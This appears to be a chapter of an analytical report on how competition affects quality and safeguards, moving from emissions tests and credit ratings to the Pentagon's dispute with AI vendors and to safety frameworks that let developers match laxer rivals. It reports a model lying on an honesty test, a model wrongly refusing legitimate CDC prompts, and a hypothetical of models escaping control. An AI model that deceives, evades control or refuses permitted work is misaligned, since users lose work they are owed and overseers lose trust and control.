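Fixed prices don't protect quality if customers want less of it. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, licenses private garages to do them, and sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers want their cars to pass, and when a car passes that should have failed, other people breathe most of the pollution.

A garage that inspects cars too strictly loses business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed inspection were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When they leave, the garage can also lose their servicing and repair work, which is worth much more than the inspection fee. Servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such bills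 as gross profit.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and controlled for the cars' model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed on average, roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

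A higher pass rate could have a cause other than cheating, such as better-maintained cars in busy areas. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at groups where cheating should be easier or more tempting.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra competitor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Model year 2001 or later | About zero |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
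| Older garages | +0.07 |
| Luxury cars | About zero |
| Garages that test only their owner's fleet | No increase |

The most telling result is that the pass rate rose with competition for older cars, which are easier to pass by trickery, rather than for newer ones. A mechanic can wipe the fault codes from a car's computer, and the warning light then stays off until the computer has rerun its checks. Inspectors may test a car from 2000 or earlier while two of these checks are incomplete, but only one may be incomplete for later models.

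Luxury car owners were less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less reason to please them. Garages that served only a company's or a city's own vehicles had no customers to lose. New garages were stricter than others when they had no competitors nearby, but they responded to competition about four times as strongly as other garages did. They couldn't attract drivers with a lower fee, and 40% of them closed within a year.

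The study's main weakness is that garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not regard their results as definitive proof of cause and effect. The effect is also small, implying about 39,000 wrongly passed tests out of 28 million over four years. But the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions, so a few wrong passes can add a lot of pollution. Audits did not eliminate the problem, although the state carried out nearly 7,000 in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

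### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The rated company usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one, which makes borrowing cheaper. An agency that is too generous may not suffer for years, because companies rarely default and many bonds run for a decade or more.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market for credit ratings. A third agency, Fitch, then grew quickly, from fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

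Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step rise, for example from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and accounted for its finances.

The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Ratings were also less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded.

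Becker and Milbourn favor Klein and Leffler's general explanation of why sellers stay honest. A rating agency stays strict to protect its future profits, so it has less reason to be strict when a new competitor reduces those profits. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid them, so companies were probably not just picking the most generous agency.

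Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* An industry may have some feature that both attracts Fitch and leads to higher ratings. After they accounted for such features, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their result weakens the case that competition inflated ratings in this market, although it doesn't directly address the finding about defaults.

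Evidence from other places supports Becker and Milbourn. *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 2023) describes a study of companies in many countries, which found that the global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. In South Korea, specialist agencies estimate the value of bonds for financial institutions. *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* (Aobdia, Kim and Stice, 2024) found that these estimates became more inflated after a new agency entered. The effect was stronger for bonds that nobody was trading, because they had no market price that could expose an inflated estimate.

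Competition can also improve ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. After Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in its risk. An agency paid by investors has no reason to inflate a company's rating, and investors can compare its ratings with S&P's.

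But having investors pay does not guarantee better ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that compared with Egan-Jones's ratings, S&P's were stricter and more accurate, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. This is consistent with Xia, since S&P may be more accurate partly because Egan-Jones also rates the same companies.

Becker and Milbourn also mention two markets where competition seems to have improved financial judgments. When S&P began to rate insurance companies, which only one agency had rated until then, the ratings became more informative. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts, whose forecasts investors can check within months and who are paid indirectly by the investors who use those forecasts.

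### Savings that the contract does not mention

A government that hires a company to run a prison cannot put everything it wants in the contract. It can set the number of beds and meals, but it can hardly specify how calmly a guard should respond to a fight. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models such contracts by assuming that whoever runs a service can look for ways to save money, which may lower quality, and for ways to improve quality.

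A private contractor can make any saving that the contract doesn't forbid, and it keeps all the money. Because it ignores the harm to quality, it puts too much effort into finding savings. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher fee with the government, and it gets only part of the benefit. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change and receives a smaller share of the benefit, so the manager does less harm but also has fewer useful ideas.

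Suppose that spending *e* thousand dollars a year looking for savings cuts a prison's costs by 20√*e* thousand dollars a year. A contractor spends $100,000 and saves $200,000. A public manager who receives a quarter of the net benefit to society spends far less. The table shows society's gain after subtracting the harm to quality and the cost of the search.

| Harm per dollar saved | Private contractor | Public manager | Best possible |
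|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 80 | 35 | 81 |
| 80 cents | −60 | 2 | 4 |

The contractor is nearly ideal if most savings come from better boilers, but the public manager, despite doing very little, is better if they come from hiring lower-paid guards and training them less. Hart and his co-authors worried about this second kind of saving in prisons, especially those holding violent inmates.

Competition for the contract doesn't solve this problem, because a company that plans to save money on guards can bid less, like the careless vendors in the auctions described earlier. Competition for users can help with schools, because parents can take their children out of a bad one, but not with prisons, because prisoners can't leave.

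### Which of these markets AI services resemble

No older market matches AI services closely, but each shares some of their features.

| Older market | What AI services share with it | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Buyers see price and speed better than rare failures, and often choose for other people | AI prices also fall because the technology becomes cheaper to run |
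| Hospitals after 2006 | Customers can compare published scores and switch | Nobody fixes the price |
| Emissions tests | Some customers want leniency, and strangers bear the harm | Most customers want useful work, not just a favourable decision |
| Credit ratings | Serious failures are rare and may appear late | The customer usually relies on the answer and wants it to be right |
| Private prisons | The contract cannot list every precaution, and the vendor keeps what it saves | Most buyers can replace a vendor more easily than a government can replace a prison |

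One AI vendor's service can resemble several of these markets. When a retailer uses a support agent to answer questions about returns, the retailer wants correct answers and soon hears about wrong ones. Competition should improve this part of the service, much as it improved hospitals that patients could compare. The retailer can hardly see rare errors, just as buyers of hospital care could hardly see heart attack deaths in the 1990s. The shopper, like a prisoner, didn't choose the vendor and may have no other way to reach the shop.

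The garages are the closest parallel for safeguards against misuse. A vendor that loosens its filters may please both fraudsters and honest customers tired of wrongful refusals, while the victims of fraud have no say. But a bank that buys a support agent may have to compensate those victims, so, like Tsoy's travel agencies, it has a reason to pay for safety.

The credit rating market is a better comparison for companies that test AI models for a fee. If a vendor can choose its evaluator and wants a good report, having more evaluators could lead to more lenient reports.

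Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms do not necessarily encourage misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising. A vendor that specialises in medical or legal work may keep its customers without matching the cheapest general service. The New York results suggest that leniency is more likely to appear first among new vendors, with customers who can easily leave, and in safeguards that a vendor can loosen without leaving evidence.

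## Loosening safeguards to win government contracts

The American military has far more bargaining power than any one of the drivers who wanted New York's garages to be lenient. In 2025 and 2026 it bought AI from four competing developers and pressed them to accept fewer limits on how it could use their models. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented, so it offers a test of whether a buyer can use competition between vendors to get weaker safeguards.

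### From the first contracts to the ban on Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the four were to compete for individual orders. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, in which the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The later dispute was about permitted uses, not price.

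The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of that quarrel. The military was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

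In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and allow "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised such concerns. This remark is the most direct evidence that the Pentagon used competition as leverage.

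Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon deal hours after publicly supporting Anthropic's stand.

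The Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude in early March. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that 25 "power users" compared models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), by May the Pentagon had also issued contracts for AI on its classified systems to other companies, including SpaceX, which had merged with xAI.

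### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sabotage of military systems by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
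| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |
| View of the motive | Punishment for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| View of the risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Anthropic could change later versions of Claude |

The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once it was running there. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from whomever it liked, but found the wider punishment illegal.

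The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. The majority required no hostile motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent authorised military uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive subversion, not openly stated restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated a threat.

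On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

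Meanwhile, the Pentagon has replaced Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to move all classified work to other models by October. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report from 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The change took longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems.

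### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept, a news outlet, obtained the records that Biddle describes through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract called P00003, would require OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates".

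Whether OpenAI ever agreed to this is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both sides signed a separate document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that version was not final.

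OpenAI says the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said no active contract with OpenAI includes the phrase. Neither has released a full contract that would settle the matter. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

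| | What the Pentagon asked for | What OpenAI signed | What OpenAI delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful use | "All lawful purposes", with some limits | Access to its models on classified networks |
| Refusals | "Minimal refusal rates" | Not this phrase, according to OpenAI and the Pentagon | Safety-trained models with safeguards, according to OpenAI |

The records are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they only weakly indicate what it received. Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for the models OpenAI supplied.

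Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that a low refusal rate probably meant few safeguards or none. But it could also mean that a model accepts proper government requests that a model built for the public would refuse. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

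Suppose a military user sends 10,000 requests, and 20 of them are for something the contract forbids. A model that refuses exactly those 20 has a refusal rate of 0.2%, while one with no safeguards has a rate of zero. A contract that requires only the lowest possible rate favours the second model. A better clause would set separate targets for permitted and forbidden requests.

### Limits on use and technical safeguards

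The two companies relied in different proportions on limits on use, which are promises by the customer, and technical safeguards, which change what the model does or block its answers. This makes it hard to say which company offered the Pentagon less protection against misuse.

Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. Claude Gov had been through safety training, but the software that can block harmful activity in the commercial version only recorded risk scores for prompts in Claude Gov, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken its promise, Anthropic would have had no technical means of finding out.

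OpenAI accepted broader wording but claims stronger technical protection. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company runs its own safeguards, provides its models only through the cloud, and involves staff with security clearances in the work. It criticises other developers for reducing technical safeguards in military work and relying mainly on usage policies.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than the company's stated "red lines". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in the current rules even if the government later changes them. The published excerpt gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that triggers the limit.

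OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a copy of the model on board. A drone that lost its connection could not use a cloud model, but one with a working data link could, in principle, still take instructions from it. OpenAI's own filters and staff would have to prevent that use.

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the surveillance clause within days, after many researchers and policy experts criticised the deal. Wording added on 2 March prohibits the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. Altman later said that rushing the original deal was a mistake. The new wording covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it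 doesn't address one of Anthropic's worries, that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The D.C. Circuit majority worried that Anthropic could change how future versions of Claude behave. OpenAI can change its future models too, and it also runs filters, which it can update at any time, on the Pentagon's requests. If technical control were the main danger, OpenAI's arrangement would look at least as risky. The more important difference seems to be that OpenAI accepted the clause.

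The terms Google and xAI accepted are less clear because the government had not released their classified contracts when Biddle wrote. Hegseth's January order implies that the contracts contain the "any lawful use" wording.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The Pentagon's case is based on democratic authority. Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts limit it, but no one elected the executives of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. One of his officials told the California court that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it during an operation to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander could hardly depend on a supplier that might refuse such a request.

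Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this concern. Khlaaf worries that private companies are making decisions about warfare that should belong to the state, including decisions about the safeguards that constrain military use. On this view, limits written into law by Congress would be better than limits each vendor negotiates for itself.

Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions, but he considered Anthropic's product too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. A manufacturer that knows its tyres fail at high speed may reasonably refuse to sell them for racing, even though racing is legal. He also argued that surveillance law predates AI. A government may lawfully buy or collect many scattered facts about a person, and AI makes it easy to combine them for millions of people. A clause allowing "all lawful use" may then permit something that lawmakers never considered.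 Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* places this clause at the centre of the public debate, in which observers suspected that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than those Anthropic had sought.

The veto argument is strongest when the government has no alternative. If it can easily buy from someone else, a vendor that declines a use only gives up a sale. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors and Amodei's repeated offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers therefore both weaken Hegseth's complaint. But the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, and during that time it depended on a company whose limits it rejected. A fair compromise might let vendors refuse new uses before signing a contract but require long notice before they withdraw from existing ones.

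### Nearly free AI for federal agencies

AI vendors also competed on price for government business, in a separate set of deals. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for a year for $1. A few days later, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to agencies, Congress and the courts. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

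A vendor that charges an agency $1 for the first year is paying to win a customer. Suppose the agency has 10,000 employees and each costs the vendor $5 a month to serve. The vendor loses about $600,000 in the first year. If the agency then pays $20 a month per employee, the vendor makes a profit of $1.8 million in the second year. The offer is worthwhile if the agency has at least a one-in-three chance of staying for that second year, and a lower chance is enough if it might stay for several.

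When every vendor charges almost nothing, a vendor can't win by cutting its price further, so it has to offer something else, such as a better model, more help from engineers or fewer restrictions. Near-free offers could therefore lead vendors to compete by loosening safeguards. There is no clear public evidence that they have, and the dispute over permitted uses arose in the Pentagon's contracts, which were worth far more.

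Federal agencies dropped Anthropic despite its low price. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended all its models on USAi, the agency's AI platform for federal staff. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The California court later ruled that the president's order to agencies was unlawful retaliation, but a vendor offering a low price now has to consider that a political dispute could end the relationship before the vendor makes any money.

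The government still had some interest in Anthropic. In April the company gave some agencies access to Mythos, a powerful new model for finding flaws in software. According to news reports that month, cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A vendor can more easily keep its limits when buyers cannot get its product elsewhere.

### Customers and staff who favoured the refusal

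Anthropic also benefited somewhat from refusing. Downloads of its Claude app rose after the dispute, which suggests that vendors don't always lose business by keeping a safeguard. Anthropic's rivals could see that some people cared about the issue, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within three days.

The downloads are weak evidence that customers will pay for safety, though. The app is free to install, and weeks of news coverage would probably have attracted new users to any company. Some people may have been reacting more to the president's attack on Anthropic than to the company's limits. A stronger test would be whether the new users were paying customers several months later.

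A public refusal also makes front-page news, so it can win a vendor customers without giving it more reason to pay for hidden work such as testing or staff review. The limits applied to military work, so they did not protect the app's users from faulty answers.

Employees also put some pressure on vendors. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google staff acting in a personal capacity filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move between companies, so a developer that loosens its limits to win one customer may find it harder to keep its researchers. The brief does not show how many would leave.

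### How far the Pentagon resembles other buyers

An ordinary customer that dislikes a vendor's terms can take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also threaten the vendor's business with other customers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, compared with at most $200 million from its Pentagon agreement.

This makes it hard to interpret a rival's decision to accept the Pentagon's terms. Suppose a contract would bring a vendor $40 million in profit but require it to drop a safeguard, which would cost it $60 million because other customers and staff would leave. The vendor would refuse an ordinary buyer. But if the buyer could also destroy $100 million of the vendor's other profits, refusing would cost $140 million and the vendor would give in. We can't tell from OpenAI's decision alone whether it made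 its deal because it thought the terms were good, wanted the business or feared the same treatment.

Anthropic's earlier concessions are more relevant to ordinary markets, because large private buyers could plausibly obtain similar ones. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers before anyone threatened it with a designation, and in negotiations it agreed to drop all but two of its remaining restrictions. Some of these changes may have been harmless, because an intelligence agency has legitimate reasons to do things that a member of the public does not. The changes were also separate from Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety framework.

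A bank that may have to compensate fraud victims has a reason to keep safeguards, whereas the Pentagon wanted the power to decide for itself, and many of the people mass surveillance would harm are not parties to the contract. The closest private parallel is a large customer whose use of AI could hurt outsiders, such as a company that wants to track people across the internet. If one vendor refuses, the customer can ask another, unless a law or a common contract standard applies to all vendors.

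The dispute is poor evidence about cutting costs. Unlike the buyers in the auctions described earlier, the Pentagon did not choose the lowest bidder, and no vendor is known to have saved money by accepting its terms. The dispute does show that a vendor can lose a contract over a limit on use when the buyer can see the limit and objects to it.

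## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that set the tests and safeguards they require before releasing a model. Several let a company require less if a rival offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, reports that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took rivals' models into account when judging their own risk.

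These companies assess "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline is often a world without the model, which is uncontroversial. Using a rival's product as the baseline is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for looser rules on the grounds that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

### What the clauses allow

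OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework rates dangerous abilities, such as hacking, as "High" or "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out what OpenAI must do before it relaxes a requirement, including making a public announcement. The table compares this clause with four others. Williams and colleagues reproduce the wording of every clause except Anthropic's newest, which comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

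| Company and version | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, sees no meaningful rise in the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival | The change, with information to show that OpenAI is still more protective |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (old policy) | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The rival poses a serious risk, and Anthropic would add little to it | The overall level of risk; Anthropic would also urge the US government to act |
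| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from rivals | The board and an independent trust approve, if this argument plays a major role | How rivals' models and safeguards compare, and how that affected the decision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | Covers protection against theft of the model | None in the clause |
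| Meta, February 2025 | The feared harm could happen without Meta's model | Meta's model then doesn't count as a "critical" risk | None in the definition |

OpenAI is the only one of the four companies to promise that it will stay more protective than the careless rival. Under Meta's definition, a rival's release can keep Meta's model out of the strictest category from the start, so Meta never has to lower a safeguard or announce a change. These terms may not last, as OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

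Anthropic's current policy also lists situations in which the company must delay "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or could dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary.

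Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when a company has the most reason to hurry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, or stronger ones, and this promise does not depend on what rivals do.

### The case for matching a lax rival

If a company pays for a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, but an equally capable rival has no filter, an attacker can use the rival's model and the first company's spending prevents nothing. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument, saying that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy.

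Such a clause might also discourage rivals from cutting safety first, as the threat of retaliation does in the two-vendor game described earlier. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage if it uses its clause, but they also make the clause a weak deterrent.

Williams and colleagues accept that the basic argument is intuitive, but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to establish how dangerous the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would increase the total risk. Developers struggle to judge the danger of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underrate its rivals' safeguards.

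Even if a company judges its rival correctly, matching the rival's lower standards can raise total risk. For misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the lax model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 100 would-be fraudsters ask the company's model for help and its filter blocks them all. If 70 switch to the rival's model and 30 give up, removing the filter helps 30 more fraudsters.

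The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second such model nearly doubles the risk, and with ten, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.6%, assuming the risks are independent. Yet each developer has added at most one percentage point and could honestly call its contribution small. Williams and colleagues also warn that one careless company could trigger several rivals' clauses at once.

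They also caution that a company that recognises a danger, introduces a safeguard and later weakens it would find it hard to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Why matching adds accidents

Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because ordinary users suffer them without looking for a dangerous model. Examples include bad health advice and harm to users' mental health. Each extra person who uses a poorly protected model adds to the total:

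expected accidents = careful company's users × its accident rate + lax rival's users × its accident rate.

Suppose a careful company has 9 million users and 10 serious accidents per million users each year, while a lax rival has 1 million users and 50 accidents per million.

| What the larger company does | Its accidents | Rival's accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 90 | 50 | 140 |
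| Keeps them and loses half its users to the rival | 45 | 275 | 320 |
| Weakens them, to 40 accidents per million | 360 | 50 | 410 |
| Matches the rival | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Matching the rival more than triples the number of accidents, because the larger company exposes nine times as many people. In the third row, the company is still more protective than its rival, as OpenAI promises to be, but accidents nearly triple. OpenAI's other condition, on overall risk, would rule this out if the company counted such accidents, but that condition refers only to "severe harm".

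The best reply is that a careful company may lose its customers to the lax one. In this example, the third row is the better choice only if keeping the safeguards would drive away more than three-quarters of the company's users. Matching the rival completely never helps, because the total would be the same 500 even if every user left.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Williams and colleagues trace the broader clause to October 2024. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was still committed then to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

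The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now publishes safety goals instead, which it does not treat as hard commitments, along with regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

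Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, pushed for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not. Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether earlier statements had promised this.

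These statements are unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, though the company may have had other reasons. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, so the change does not appear to be a response to evidence that the models were less dangerous than it had feared.

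Anthropic may also have concluded that the old rule was bad. A rule is hard to apply if nobody can measure its threshold, and Anthropic now considers fixed lists of required controls too rigid. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Karnofsky said the old policy created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a faulty threshold is a reason to write a better one. Competition, unlike a faulty threshold, explains why Anthropic's promise to delay should depend on having a lead.

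Politics is harder to separate from competition. Anthropic said that policymakers had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The new policy also took effect on the day the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, but the company could hardly have rewritten the whole document in response to one meeting. The political climate probably mattered mainly because it made a law binding every developer less likely. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the companies stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race they now cite.

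If rivals verifiably accepted the same restraint and Anthropic then restored its promise, that would be better evidence that competition was the main cause. According to Lawfare, the company said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Outsiders could also look for a safety cut that comes soon after a rival's release and covers only the danger that the rival neglected. Internal documents from before the decision would also help, because they would show which reasons the company discussed before it had to explain itself in public.

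### Releases that tested the rules

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. Her account covers several releases that, in the group's view, departed from company policy.

| Release | Company's rule | Alleged departure | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High hacking ability requires safeguards against a model acting against its instructions | The safeguards did not meet the required standard | The wording was ambiguous; the rule applies only to models that can also act independently for long periods |
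| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | A material rise in performance requires new tests | A score on a reasoning test rose from 31.1% to 84.6%, but Google pointed to tests of an older model | It had run additional tests, which confirmed that the model was safe |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release if a model lies more than half the time on a test of honesty | The model scored 71.9% a week after xAI published the rule | The limit did not apply to a coding model |

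The GPT-5.3-Codex case is the hardest to settle. OpenAI admitted in its own safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It read the rule as depending on independence, which it said it had no robust way to measure. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, found the original wording clear. No independent body could decide between OpenAI and these critics before the release.

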